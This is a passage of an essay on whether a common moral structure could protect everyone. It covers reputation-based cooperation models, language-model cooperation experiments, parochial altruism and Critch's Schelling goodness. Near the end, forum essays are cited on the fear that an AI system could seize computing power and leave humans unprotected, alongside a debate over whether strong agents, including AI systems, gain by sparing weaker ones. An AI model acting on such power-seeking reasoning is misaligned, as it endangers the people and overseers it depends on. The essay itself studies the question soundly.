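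In a prisoner's dilemma, such as the valley's raiding game, *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. In a snowdrift game, *T* > *R* > *S* > *P*. For example, when fallen rock blocks a mountain pass, each of two carters would like the other to clear it, but would rather clear it alone than stay stuck. In a stag hunt, *R* > *T* > *P* > *S*. Two hunters who go after a stag together eat best, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets the worst result, so each wants to do what the other does. Peña and colleagues consider only games in which two cooperators earn more in total than a cooperator and a defector (2*R* > *T* + *S*).

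They also allowed norms to use more information. An observer can consider both people's reputations and actions, which makes 16 situations to judge and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible norms. Paired with the 16 strategies, these give 1,048,576 moral systems. Swapping the labels "good" and "bad" throughout a system doesn't change how anyone behaves, so only 524,800 are distinct.

Each system gets two scores. The cooperation index is the probability that a randomly chosen person cooperates once reputations have settled. The stability index measures how well the system resists newcomers who judge by the same norm but follow another strategy. For each of three kinds of dilemma, Peña and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of payoffs and counted how often the existing strategy earned strictly more than all 15 alternatives, then averaged the results. In the main test, people who meant to cooperate failed 2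 percent of the time, and observers gave the wrong label 2 percent of the time.

A cluster of 1,024 systems scored high on both measures and were clearly more stable than all the others. They all have "discriminating" strategies, meaning that a person in good standing cooperates with good people and defects against bad ones. Their norms are also "consistent" with their strategies, so people judge others by the standard they act on themselves.

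Let *p*(*x*, *y*) be what the strategy prescribes for a person with reputation *x* who meets one with reputation *y*. When the other person follows the strategy by doing *p*(*y*, *x*), a consistent norm gives the first person a good reputation if he does *p*(*x*, *y*) and a bad one if he does the opposite. This determines eight of the norm's 16 judgments. The other eight, about cases in which the other person has deviated from the strategy, can each be good or bad, so each strategy has 2⁸ = 256 consistent norms.

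Consistency works because it helps people who follow the strategy recognise one another. If a norm is inconsistent, some rule-breakers will have good reputations at least as often as people who keep the rules. Others will then cooperate with these rule-breakers, who may end up better off.

The four discriminating strategies differ only in what a person in bad standing does. The table shows how the consistent version of each performs when people always do what they intend and wrong labels become vanishingly rare.

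| Strategy | Bad person meets a good one | Bad person meets a bad one | Where it is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | Cooperates | Defects | All prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts, two-thirds of snowdrift games |
| **Contrite** | Cooperates | Cooperates | All three dilemmas |
| **Obfuscated** | Defects | Cooperates | All snowdrift games and stag hunts, two-thirds of prisoner's dilemmas |
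| **Petulant** | Defects | Defects | All snowdrift games and stag hunts, two-thirds of prisoner's dilemmas |

The petulant strategy has a parallel in the herding clan. A petulant person who loses his good reputation defects against everyone, and his neighbours think better of him for it. Peña and colleagues compare this with honour cultures, in which people lose respect if they let an insult pass. They suggest that such cultures may be one of several workable ways to sustain cooperation, rather than a breakdown of it. The comparison is loose, because nobody in the model can take revenge on the particular person who wronged him.

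Petulance fails in some prisoner's dilemmas because it lets habitual defectors regain a good reputation too easily. A defector gets *T* from a good partner and loses his good reputation. In the next round his partner defects too, so he gets only *P*, but his defiance counts as good under the norm and restores his reputation. Over two rounds he earns *T* + *P*, while people who keep the rules earn 2*R*. In the valley's raiding game, where *T* is 5, *P* is 1 and *R* is 3, both totals are 6. If a raid brought in slightly more, constant raiders would earn more than people who keep the rules.

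### Why contrition makes the difference

The contrite and standard strategies differ only when two people in bad standing meet, so these meetings determine which strategy does better. When nearly everyone is in good standing, such meetings are rare and happen only after mistakes.

The payoffs for the carters at the rockfall are illustrative. If both clear the road, each gets 4. If only one does, he gets 3 and the other gets 4.5. If both wait, each gets 1.

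Suppose first that everyone else follows the standard strategy, with a norm consistent with it, and that a contrite newcomer with a bad reputation meets a local who also has one. The newcomer clears the road and the local waits, so the newcomer gets 3. The norm required him to defect against a bad person, so he stays bad. In the next round he almost certainly meets someone good. He clears the road again, and his partner waits because good people don't cooperate with bad ones. The newcomer gets another 3 and regains his good reputation.

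A local in the same position waits in the first round, and so does his partner. He gets only 1, but the norm requires waiting, so he becomes good at once. In the next round he and a good partner clear the road together, and he gets 4. His total is 5 and the newcomer's is 6, so contrition earns a higher total even where people disapprove of it, and it can spread.

Now suppose that everyone else is contrite and the newcomer follows the standard strategy. When he meets another person in bad standing, he waits while the other clears the road. He gets 4.5 but stays in bad standing because the norm required him to cooperate. In the next round he clears the road for a good partner, who waits, and he gets 3. A contrite local would have cooperated in both rounds, with a cooperating partner each time.

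| Everyone else is | Person in bad standing | First round | Second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Contrite newcomer | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Standard | Standard local | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Contrite | Standard newcomer | 4.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Contrite | Contrite local | 4 | 4 | 8 |

A contrite newcomer among standard players gets 2*S*, while the locals get *R* + *P*. He can do better than they do only in snowdrift games, where cooperating alone is better than nobody cooperating. A standard newcomer among contrite players gets *T* + *S*, while they get 2*R*. He always does worse, because 2*R* > *T* + *S* in every game in the study.

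Peña and colleagues study what they call righteous systems, in which almost everyone cooperates and has a good reputation. They assume that people never fail to carry out an intended action and that the rate of wrong labels approaches zero. They prove that, under these conditions, a righteous system is stable in every dilemma they consider if and only if its strategy is the contrite discriminator and its norm is consistent with that strategy.

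The proof starts with 114,688 righteous systems and eliminates candidates in stages. Of these, 12,800 resist people who always defect in every dilemma. Only 4,608 also resist people who always cooperate, and 256 of those resist the other discriminating strategies as well. The simulations suggest that the result doesn't depend on almost perfect accuracy, since these 256 were also the most stable at every error rate tested except the highest rate of wrong labels.

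### Why only one of the leading eight survives

All of the leading eight use discriminating strategies and are stable in every prisoner's dilemma, but most fail in other games. L1, L3, L4 and L7 let a good person cooperate with a bad one and stay good. Suppose a hunter in bad standing joins a stag hunt to make amends. A good hunter who goes with him eats stag, while one who shuns him eats less. People who cooperate with everyone therefore do better than those who shun, unless they lose their good standing for it.

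L5 and L8 do condemn that kind of mercy, but they are inconsistent. Under both, a person in bad standing should refuse to help another bad person. Yet under L5 he becomes good even if he helps, and under L8 he stays bad even if he refuses. L6 is consistent but not contrite, so it fails in some snowdrift games. Only L2 is both consistent and contrite, and Peña and colleagues call it the "leading one". It differs from L1 only in that a good person who helps a bad one becomes bad.

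For the proposal, though, it matters more whether cooperation survives than whether a particular moral system does. If people who always cooperate took over in a stag hunt, nobody would be worse off. A defector among them would get *T*, which in that game is less than the *R* he would get by cooperating. But these people would be at risk if they also faced prisoner's dilemmas, where a defector among unconditional cooperators gets the highest payoff. L2 is safe in both games, and people who follow it don't need to know which one they are playing.

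### What the common structure protects

This is the most precise support so far for the first premise, that all moral systems share a structure. However, it covers only successful systems, and a code that leads to constant defection is still a moral system in the ordinary sense.

The models also offer some help with the fourth and fifth premises. The models don't depend on anything specifically human, since the agents need only see or hear what others do, remember a label and prefer higher payoffs. Once everyone follows a stable system, each agent has a reason to comply because none can do better by switching strategy alone. But that reason exists only where everyone already judges by the same norm.

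The second premise, that the structure includes protection from harm, has less support. In all 1,024 systems, people in good standing defect against people in bad standing. Defecting only means withholding help in the donation game, but it means robbery in the valley's raiding game. Any workable pact probably has to allow some response to those who break it, and contrition at least gives them a quick way to regain good standing. But L2 also penalises anyone who helps a person in bad standing. The monks must feed any traveller who knocks, and under L2 a monk would lose his good standing for feeding a traveller in bad standing.

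"Good" also means very little here. Peña and colleagues compare consistency with the Golden Rule, but point out that consistency is about how to judge people rather than how to treat them. A consistent person holds others to the standard he keeps himself, and since the raiders' chief does this, he would pass this test as easily as he passed Hare's.

The mathematics also does not determine who belongs to the population. A raiding band could follow L2 among its own members, and the calculation would not include its captives.

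### When people disagree about who is good

The theorem also relies on simplifications that matter in real life. It treats everyone as either good or bad, and it assumes that everyone hears the same news, agrees about everyone's reputation, and judges by the same norm. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* points out that in experiments, norms vary from person to person. The theorem also covers only interactions between two people. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) begins to extend the theory to larger groups, but researchers don't yet know which of the more complex norms work there.

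Agreement about reputations may be the most important of these assumptions. Glynatsi and colleagues, who also rely on it, call it "a strong idealization". Without it, a disagreement about one person can spread to others. Suppose Ada and Bela both use Stern Judging, and a herder refuses to help a pedlar. Ada thinks the pedlar is honest, so she now considers the herder bad. Bela thinks the pedlar is a cheat, so he considers the herder good. When a miller later helps the herder, Ada thinks worse of the miller and Bela thinks better of him.

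Strict norms such as Judging and Stern Judging fail to sustain cooperation once people disagree, according to *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025). In 2018, Hilbe and colleagues studied private, noisy and incomplete information and, according to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), identified conditions in which the leading eight lose stability when people's observations diverge. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* reports that a population can split into subgroups that hardly cooperate with one another.

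Peña and colleagues leave private opinions for later research. Their preferred norm, L2, judges people in good standing exactly as Stern Judging does, so the quarrel about the pedlar could spread the same way. L2 might recover better, because two people in bad standing can redeem themselves by helping each other, but the theorem doesn't cover this.

*Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* proposes one possible remedy, which is to use finer grades of opinion than good and bad so that a single disputed act need not ruin a reputation. Another is gossip, which can bring opinions together. In the model in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), opinions are private and disagreement is greatest before anyone gossips, while unlimited gossip leads everyone to agree.

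But gossip can't settle a disagreement about the norm itself, because the clan and the guild might agree on every detail of what a man did and still give him opposite labels. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) models two groups that can judge by different norms, and the group whose norm gives it an advantage in reputation grows at the other's expense. Stern Judging does well in that model because it discourages opportunism without penalising justified refusals. This competition might eventually produce a single shared norm, but only by replacing one group's norm with the other's, whereas the proposal calls for an agreement between groups that keep their own codes.

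### Simulations with language models

Some researchers have replaced the simple agents of these models with language models, which can argue, gossip and explain their choices. Language models learn from human writing, including folk tales about reputation and textbooks on game theory. If they cooperate, they may be repeating what people have written about cooperation, so their cooperation doesn't show what agents that inherited nothing from humans would do.

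*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) is an early study that tested whether 15 models could share a resource without exhausting it. In one version of the simulation, five agents fish the same lake for up to 12 months. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit. From a full lake, the agents can safely take 10 tons each. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. Two other versions replace the lake with a pasture and a river. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource from collapsing for the full 12 months in 53.3 percent of runs, and most of the others never did.

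Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory to prompt the question "What if everybody does that?", which is close to Kant's test of a universal law. The agents' resources lasted four months longer on average. However, the sentence also gave the exact sustainable limit by stating how much everyone could take before stocks would shrink. The agents may have benefited from that number more than from the moral question. All of these models are now well out of date, so their failures are weak evidence about current systems.

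Moral language can affect what agents do, but not reliably. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, tested nine models in prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, in which each player can contribute to a shared fund or benefit from it without contributing. Some versions were neutral, while others had a moral story, such as a company deciding whether to violate its users' privacy to gain customers. All nine models cooperated more when there was a moral story, but the size of the increase varied. GPT-4o-mini's cooperation rate rose from 32.8 to 76.3 percent, while Qwen-3-235B's rose from 0 to only 7.9 percent. No model chose the moral option consistently, even though the story made clear which option that was.

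Zhu and colleagues tested indirect reciprocity. Their agents played the donation game, were told to maximise their own long-term payoff, and never met the same agent twice. Without gossip, six of the eight models never helped anyone. When recipients could gossip, telling the whole group how a donor had behaved, the models helped between 60 and 100 percent of the time. When the agents knew the game would end, most of the models built for step-by-step reasoning did not help, even with gossip, as the theory predicts.

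The agents helped a persistent defector less and less as gossip about its behaviour spread. In another test, two agents defected constantly, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still did better than these two, because they compared the gossip with their own experience.

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the gossip with signals of 0 or 1. Cooperation fell sharply when nobody had told the agents which signal meant "good". In the mathematical models, everyone shares the meaning of the labels from the start, but strangers would have to establish it first.

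In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) built a more elaborate world, a prehistoric society of hunter-gatherers run by GPT-5-mini. Agents lose health over time and restore it by gathering plants or hunting animals, which is safer and more successful in groups. They can also talk, share food, rob, fight and have children, who inherit their parents' moral type.

Each run begins with two agents of each of four types. Universal agents care about everyone, and reciprocal agents care only about those who show similar concern for others. Kin-focused agents care about their families, and selfish agents about themselves. The table shows the number of runs in which each type had living members after 80 steps.

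| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Selfish agents did badly throughout. When food was scarce, they sometimes killed one another because they saw each other as rivals. But universal agents, which cared about everyone, didn't always do best. When food was plentiful, kin-focused agents survived most often, partly because they accepted the universal agents' help and spent what they saved on their own children. Zhou and colleagues got the same result when they repeated that setting with two other language models.

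Universal agents survived in all four runs in which agents couldn't see one another's types. Reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative neighbours for selfish ones and shunned them, but no agent could misread the universal agents' help. If this explanation is right, helping everyone may work better than helping selectively when people can't judge one another reliably. The theorem about contrition doesn't cover that situation.

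However, four runs are very few, since a type with an even chance of surviving each run would survive all four about one time in 16. Zhou and colleagues also say that universal agents lead when there is less time to talk, but they report that reciprocal agents survived in three of those runs and universal agents in two. The researchers also told each agent its moral type, so the simulation can offer evidence about which types last, but not about whether an agent would come to care about strangers without being told to.

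## From protecting members to protecting everyone

Nearly every human group protects its own members, and the third premise is that groups can extend this protection to all agents. One reason to doubt this is that protecting members and attacking outsiders may have the same origin. If people came to look after one another because it helped them win wars, a group's loyalty to its members may be hard to separate from its hostility to outsiders.

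### A model in which generosity and hostility evolve together

*The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) models how this could have happened among early foragers. People in the model are either altruists, who make sacrifices to benefit their group, or non-altruists. They are also either parochial, meaning hostile to other groups, or tolerant. Of the four resulting types, only parochial altruists fight.

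Altruism and parochialism both put the person who has them at a disadvantage. An altruist contributes 0.01 to a common fund, which doubles the money and divides it equally among the group's 26 members. His share of the resulting 0.02 is less than 0.001, so he would do better to contribute nothing. When two groups meet peacefully, a tolerant person gains 0.001 from each tolerant member of the other group, and a parochial person misses out on this gain. Selection within a group therefore works against both traits. War can reverse this disadvantage, because groups with more fighters tend to win and the winners' children take over the losers' land.

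Suppose, to take invented numbers, that half the clan is tolerant and 40 percent of it are parochial altruists, while 80 percent of the guild is tolerant and 10 percent are parochial altruists. When they meet, the model works like this:

1. The chance of a peaceful meeting is the product of the two tolerant shares, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the chance of a hostile one is 0.6.
2. A hostile meeting turns into war with a probability equal to the difference between the two shares of fighters, which is 0.3. The overall chance of war is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.
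3. If war comes, the clan wins with probability 0.5 + 0.3/2 = 0.65. Otherwise the war ends in a draw.
4. Either way, about 14 percent of the fighters on each side die. If the clan wins, each surviving member of the guild then dies with probability 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75, and children of the clan take the places of the dead.

The simulation ran 20 such groups for 50,000 generations. Everyone started as a tolerant non-altruist, according to *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), Choi and Bowles's outline of the program. The population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the warlike state, an average of two-thirds of people were parochial altruists, and three-quarters of meetings between groups were hostile. In the peaceful state, an average of 4 percent of people were parochial altruists, 24 percent of meetings were hostile, and most people were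 tolerant non-altruists. Altruism and hostility could spread only together. A switch from peace to war could take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

Co-protection needs tolerant altruists, who make sacrifices for others without attacking outsiders, but they remain rare in the model. In the warlike state, people guard their own group and attack others. In the peaceful state, they trade with outsiders but sacrifice nothing to protect anybody. Tolerant altruists are rare partly because Choi and Bowles set up the model so that only people hostile to outsiders defend the group. This leaves out the watchman who would die defending the town but would never join a raid.

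### Evidence about loyalty and hostility

Choi and Bowles had no evidence that genes for these traits exist. They claimed only that a warlike predisposition, if humans have one, could have evolved together with altruism. They also pointed out that teaching can redirect or even override people's hostility toward outsiders.

*Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) reports that most scholars now find the genetic version of the model implausible. The researchers tested a cultural version, in which conflict changes people's preferences within a lifetime or a few generations. Across five studies with 1,121 participants, they measured altruism and parochialism separately. For altruism, they asked people to divide money between themselves and a member of their own group. For parochialism, they asked them to divide money between a member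 of their own group and an outsider, with nothing at stake for themselves.

In four of the five studies, people who were more generous to their own group also tended to favour it less over outsiders. In the fifth, among the Nyangatom of Ethiopia, the two traits were unrelated. Across the five studies, 43 percent of the measurements came from people who were both generous and even-handed between insiders and outsiders. Such people stay rare in the model but seem to be common in reality, at least when only small sums of money are at stake.

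These people also behave differently when they have a peaceful way to help. In one study, German football fans could keep their money or spend it in a way that helped fellow supporters and hurt fans of a rival club. Fans who were generous to their own side spent more, and so did fans who cared less about the other side. A study of American Democrats and Republicans added the option of helping one's own side without hurting the other. More generous and even-handed participants spent more on this option.

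The evidence on how conflict affects people is mixed. Nyangatom who lived near a hostile border were more generous to their own people than those who lived several days' walk away, but they were no more parochial. Nearly everyone in both places favoured a fellow Nyangatom over a member of the enemy group. In a study of Americans, each person was slightly more parochial towards groups with which they saw a sharper conflict. Choi and Bowles's model doesn't allow for this, because its parochial people are hostile to every other group. If hostility depends on who the outsiders are, the clan might make peace with the guild long before it trusted anyone else.

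Mifune (2022) reports in *Null results for the steal-framing effect on out-group aggression* that people in other experiments, which used a standard conflict game, have repeatedly shown no aggression towards outsiders. One possible explanation was that players hadn't realised an attack would benefit their own group. Mifune emphasised this benefit in two experiments with 176 Japanese students, but doing so did not produce the expected aggression.

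The prehistoric wars are in dispute. Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio (2021), in *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality*, argue that archaeologists lack evidence of widespread fighting between groups in the late Ice Age, and that the warlike peoples often cited as examples were not hunter-gatherers. War may have become worthwhile only when herding and farming concentrated resources in one place. Before that, a bad season could have given neighbours a reason to help one another. They don't claim to have settled the matter, and they admit that their own values influence what they emphasise. But if they are even partly right, loyalty within the clan may not depend on having an enemy.

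### Singer's expanding circle

Even if loyalty did begin in war, people might reason their way beyond it. The philosopher Peter Singer argues in *The Expanding Circle* that altruism began as a genetically based drive to protect relatives and members of one's community. He argues that reasoning then developed it into a consciously chosen ethic that covers a widening circle of beings.

The argument starts from the need to justify oneself. A herder who has taken a neighbour's cow can't defend himself before the clan by saying that he matters more than his neighbour. He needs a reason that others could accept. Once he grants that his interests don't count for more just because they are his, he will struggle to explain why his clan's interests should count for more just because it is his clan. If he keeps reasoning this way, he arrives at the principle that everyone's interests deserve equal weight.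 Critch takes a similar step from individuals to groups in his argument against theft.

This resembles Hare's test, but Singer wanted it to be more than a feature of language. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll on his website, Preposterous Universe, Singer said that for Hare the rule against justifying something with "because I'm Peter Singer" was just part of the grammar of moral language. Singer adopted the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's view that people can rationally judge from a standpoint broader than their own, which Sidgwick called "the point of view of the universe".

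The herder can answer that his preference for the clan isn't arbitrary. His clansmen fed him when he was a child and will avenge him if someone kills him, while the guild has done nothing for him. This is a reasonable defence of doing more for the clan, but not of robbing the guild. If he has to justify the robbery to the guildsmen, saying that they never fed him is a poor excuse. The weak point in Singer's argument is that nothing in the herder's daily life requires him to justify himself to guildsmen. He can justify himself only to his clan, as the raiders' chief does, without losing anyone's respect.

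### Security and trade

People may need favourable conditions as well as good reasons before they extend moral concern beyond their own group. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, call inclusive morality a "luxury good", meaning that it is likely to be widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions. Gains in inclusiveness can erode if harsh conditions return.

*Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress* (2016) argues that people develop an exclusive morality in response to signs that outsiders are a threat. Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio describe the theory's comparison with certain water fleas, which grow a thorny coat only if they detect chemicals associated with predators. In humans, the signs would include disease and competition for scarce resources. Our ancestors could gain from trading and finding mates in other groups, so they would have benefited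 from being hostile only when necessary.

Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio doubt that the switch works this way. They cite cross-cultural research that casts doubt on the claim that competition and disease risk make people more parochial, and they think people have more conscious control over their hostility than a water flea has over its armour. Still, Buchanan and Powell's account fits Hume's view that useful dealings between societies widen the boundaries of justice.

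Singer's account could be right, and so could Buchanan and Powell's. Reasoning might show people that the tinker's life matters as much as a clansman's, and safety might determine whether they act on it. But the tinker would then lose his protection in a famine or an epidemic, when he needed it most. A working pact might reduce this danger by making people safer, since a clan that expects the guild's help in a bad year has less reason to fear outsiders. But a pact would be hardest to start when everyone already felt threatened.

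### Agents that need nothing from the weak

Trade and fear give a group reasons to protect neighbours who can trade or fight, but no reason to protect Hume's feeble creatures, to whom he thought we would owe gentle treatment but not justice. In the philosopher David Gauthier's contract theory, set out in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), rational people accept moral limits on how they pursue their own interests because each of them gains when the others accept the limits too. This bargain also excludes anyone who brings nothing to it, because the others gain nothing by including him.

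The forum essays on morality as cooperation, which also base a shared code on mutual gain, list self-sufficiency among the ways cooperation can fail. A group has little to lose by treating its neighbours badly if it doesn't need much from them. Few people can flourish alone, but a country often can. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, for example, may have been poorer than better-connected countries, but it survived without them.

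Another danger is a single dominant agent. A lone agent has nobody to cooperate with, and an agent much stronger than the rest can take what it wants. It is hard for one person to dominate this way, because a few weaker people can overpower even the strongest man, and killing a craftsman doesn't give the killer his skills. But a country that conquers another gains its land, people and industry, and can use them for the next conquest. One fear in the essays is that an AI system could similarly take computing power and use it to take more, and that humans would lose their protection once they contributed too little to the economy.

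The essays suggest using trade to make agents depend on one another and limiting how much power any of them can hold. Both would help, but someone has to enforce the limits. A government strong enough to restrain the clan and the guild could itself become the dominant agent, so its subjects would need ways to restrain it too.

### When an agent cannot be sure it is the strongest

Hume's humans know that they are stronger than the creatures around them. But a strong agent that may one day meet a stronger one would want the stronger agent to follow norms that protect the weak, so it may gain by supporting such norms now.

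The following figures are an illustration and don't come from any measurement. An agent has to decide how it will treat whoever it meets next, before it knows which of them will be stronger. If it is stronger, it can gain 10 by exploiting the other. If it is weaker and the other exploits it, it loses 50. Under a pact that binds everyone, nobody exploits anybody, so it gets 0 in either case. Let *p* be the probability that it will be the stronger one. Without a pact, its expected result is

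10*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 60*p* − 50.

This is below 0 whenever *p* is less than 5/6, so the agent does better with the pact unless it is at least five-sixths sure of being in the dominant position.

| Chance of being the stronger | Expected result without a pact | Result under a binding pact | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −20 | 0 | Pact |
| 75% | −5 | 0 | Pact |
| 90% | +4 | 0 | No pact |
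| 99% | +9.4 | 0 | No pact |

The pact works like insurance. Binmore's foragers likewise shared food because neither knew who would come home with nothing. The agent really doesn't know its position, so it doesn't have to imagine being someone else, as people do behind Rawls's veil of ignorance.

The pact is worth joining in fewer cases if members also have to guard one another. If each member's share of the watchmen's wages is 5, the pact is worth −5 instead of 0, and an agent should join only if it is less than 75% sure of being on top.

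All of this assumes that the pact binds stronger agents too. Suppose nobody can enforce it and stronger agents ignore how others have treated the weak. An agent that exploits a weaker one then gains 10 without changing how stronger agents will treat it later, so it does better by exploiting, however unsure it is of its rank. It might want everyone to be bound by the pact and still have no reason to keep it unilaterally, just as the clan and the guild both raid in the prisoner's dilemma.

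Restraint can still pay without enforcement if some stronger agents reward it. Suppose a share *r* of them spare anyone who has a record of sparing the weak, and exploit everyone else. The remaining stronger agents exploit whoever they can. An agent that holds back expects −50(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), while one that exploits still expects 10*p* − 50(1 − *p*). Holding back is better when

50(1 − *p*)*r* > 10*p*.

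| Stronger agents that reward restraint | Restraint pays if the chance of being on top is below |
|---|---|
| All | 83% |
| Half | 71% |
| One in five | 50% |
| One in ten | 33% |
| None | Restraint never pays |

An agent that is 80 percent sure of being the strongest would gladly join a binding pact. Without enforcement, it would restrain itself only if more than 80 percent of stronger agents rewarded it for doing so.

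How much the agent gives up by showing restraint matters just as much. Suppose exploiting the weak would gain it only 0.1 instead of 10. Even if the agent is 90 percent sure of being on top, restraint is now the better choice as long as at least about one in fifty stronger agents rewards it. The argument therefore gives a powerful agent a much stronger reason to leave the weak a small territory of their own than to treat them as equals.

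### Lions, gazelles and dragons

Participants in an online forum have debated whether this reasoning makes cooperation with weaker agents optimal. The person who proposed it imagines an alliance whose members treat weaker agents as they hope to be treated by stronger ones. An agent could work out the rule and follow it without meeting another member. The proposer has in mind AI systems that might otherwise get rid of humans. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so a newly built system can't assume that nothing stronger already exists.

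The proposer had warned that lions should fear dragons. One critic answered with a story about a lion that looks around, sees no dragons, and eats the gazelles. Its descendants do the same, and they outnumber the descendants of any lion that held back. Even if a dragon punishes the lions one day, it will be too late to save the gazelles.

Other critics asked what would hold such an alliance together. Including some members might take more resources than they could ever contribute. Agents could also pretend to be weaker or stronger than they were. One critic imagined two civilisations, one that used resources to support weaker allies and one that seized whatever it could, and saw no way to tell which would win if they met. The proposer suggested the alliance should concentrate on gaining power at first and keep its weaker members safe in small protected areas, which would take few resources.

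The alliance also depends on the strongest agents being unsure of their rank. An agent that knew it was the strongest anywhere would have no selfish reason to join. If everyone knew the ranking, the second strongest could expect no mercy from the strongest, so it would have no reason to show any to the third, and so on down. The same reasoning ends cooperation in the donation game when everyone knows which round is the last.

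The proposer conceded that the case for the alliance fails if intelligent life is too rare and civilisations are too far apart. This is a large concession, because nobody knows how likely civilisations are to meet. Nobody knows what a stronger agent would reward either, and it might prefer allies who had gained power at other people's expense. The critics are right that cooperating with the weak isn't optimal in general, but a strong agent that is unsure of its rank has some reason to spare them when doing so requires little sacrifice.

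### Bostrom's notes on the weak

In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, a set of draft notes, Nick Bostrom (2022) describes moral norms as products of agreement within a group, in which powerful people have more say. He then asks whether this comes too close to the view that "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must".

He answers that norms protecting the weak can arise even when the strong have more influence. For example, one faction of an elite might promise to protect ordinary people in return for their support against another faction. Some powerful people also simply care about the weak. They can use their influence to get protection written into the norms, or spend their own resources helping people the norms don't cover. But none of this has to happen. If the guild's rich families had never fallen out, the poor might have had nobody to make a deal with.

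Bostrom also considers norms above those of any human society. He uses the term "cosmic host" for whatever beings have the most influence at the largest scale, which might be advanced civilisations, superintelligences or a god. He thinks humans have reason to consider what the cosmic host might want, just as a worker who answers to a junior manager should consider what the senior manager wants, because it affects how the junior manager will react. He guesses that the cosmic host would want us to cooperate and not to harm things it cares about.

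He gives this as one good reason to rescue a bumblebee that has strayed into the house, but he doesn't think anyone should devote a lifetime to rescuing bees. He thinks cooperation on this scale is worth some effort if it has even a small chance of working, and he hopes that modest concern would be enough for all weaker beings. As the calculation with a gain of 0.1 suggests, a small chance of reward can justify only a small sacrifice unless the reward is large.

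### Beings that cannot reciprocate

Uncertainty about rank gives people a reason to protect some of those who can't return a favour. A healthy herder may go blind or lose the use of his legs, so he has a selfish reason to support a rule that people in the valley must look after anyone disabled in this way. But he will never become an infant or an ox, so self-interest gives him no reason to insist that the pact cover either.

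Most infants will grow up to be cooperators, which gives a group some reason to protect them. That reason doesn't cover a child too ill to survive to adulthood. Such a child usually has parents who love it and won't sign a pact that leaves it out. But the Athenian father in Hume's dialogue exposed his child because he loved it. An infant in that position needs someone else, such as a neighbour or a monk, who cares about it and can influence what its parents may do.

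Animals have even fewer people to speak for them. The forum essays observe that most species that humans don't keep as pets or for food are in steep decline. Bringing animals under moral protection would clearly benefit them, but it is not clear that it would benefit humans. Before asking what is best "for the group", one must decide who belongs to it. The essays argue for making the group as large as practical, but admit that they can't derive this from first principles.

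Bostrom suggests two ways norms might come to cover beings that have no part in making them. People may generalise a rule they already have, as Singer hopes, or they may feel compassion for a wide range of creatures and bring that compassion into the norms. Either way, the protection starts with someone who does have a say. Suppose the monks want the pact to forbid cruelty to oxen. The oxen can offer the guild nothing, but the monks can offer it shelter on the mountain road in winter. The guild may agree because it needs the shelter, even if it cares nothing for oxen. The clause would then last only as long as the monks cared about the oxen and the guild needed the shelter.

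## Moral answers that strangers could coordinate on

The monks can get oxen into the pact because they can talk to the guild and offer it shelter. Civilisations that have never met can't bargain like this, and one may not know the other exists. So the fourth premise, that agents unlike humans would have or recognise the shared structure, depends on what each could work out alone.

In the 1950s the American lawyer Andrew Haley took up a version of this problem when he proposed "metalaw", a set of rules that would be valid between any intelligent species. He thought the Golden Rule would be dangerous between species, because treatment that suits humans might kill something else, so he replaced it with a rule to treat others as they would want to be treated. But that rule is hard to follow without knowing what the others want. The Austrian lawyer Ernst Fasan worked out a longer list of rules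 in a 1970 book.

*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* is the most developed recent attempt to find shared moral answers without knowing what other civilisations want. In it, Critch asks how those civilisations would answer a moral question if they were all trying to give the same answer.

### The Schelling version of a question

Critch assumes very little about the words "good" and "bad" beyond that calling a behaviour good usually encourages it and calling it bad usually discourages it. The norms he discusses, such as "lying is bad", are all pro tanto, like Gert's rules.

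He then uses a multiple-choice question *Q* and a population *P* to define a new question, *S*(*P*, *Q*): what would be the most common answer in *P* if each member answered separately, with little or no communication, and it were common knowledge that everyone was trying to give the most common answer? Common knowledge means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The table compares this question with two simpler ones that someone might ask the people of the valley.

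| Question | What a person does to answer it |
|---|---|
| Is stealing good or bad? | Gives his own opinion |
| Which answer do most people here give to that? | Estimates other people's opinions |
| Which answer would most people here give if they were all trying to match one another? | Looks for the answer that others will expect him to look for |

The last of these is the Schelling version. It refers to itself, since the right answer is whatever most people would say in reply to it, but everyone is still thinking about stealing when they choose. Critch's own example is "Is Asia big?" Someone might wonder what Asia is being compared with, but hardly anyone would doubt what a crowd trying to agree would say.

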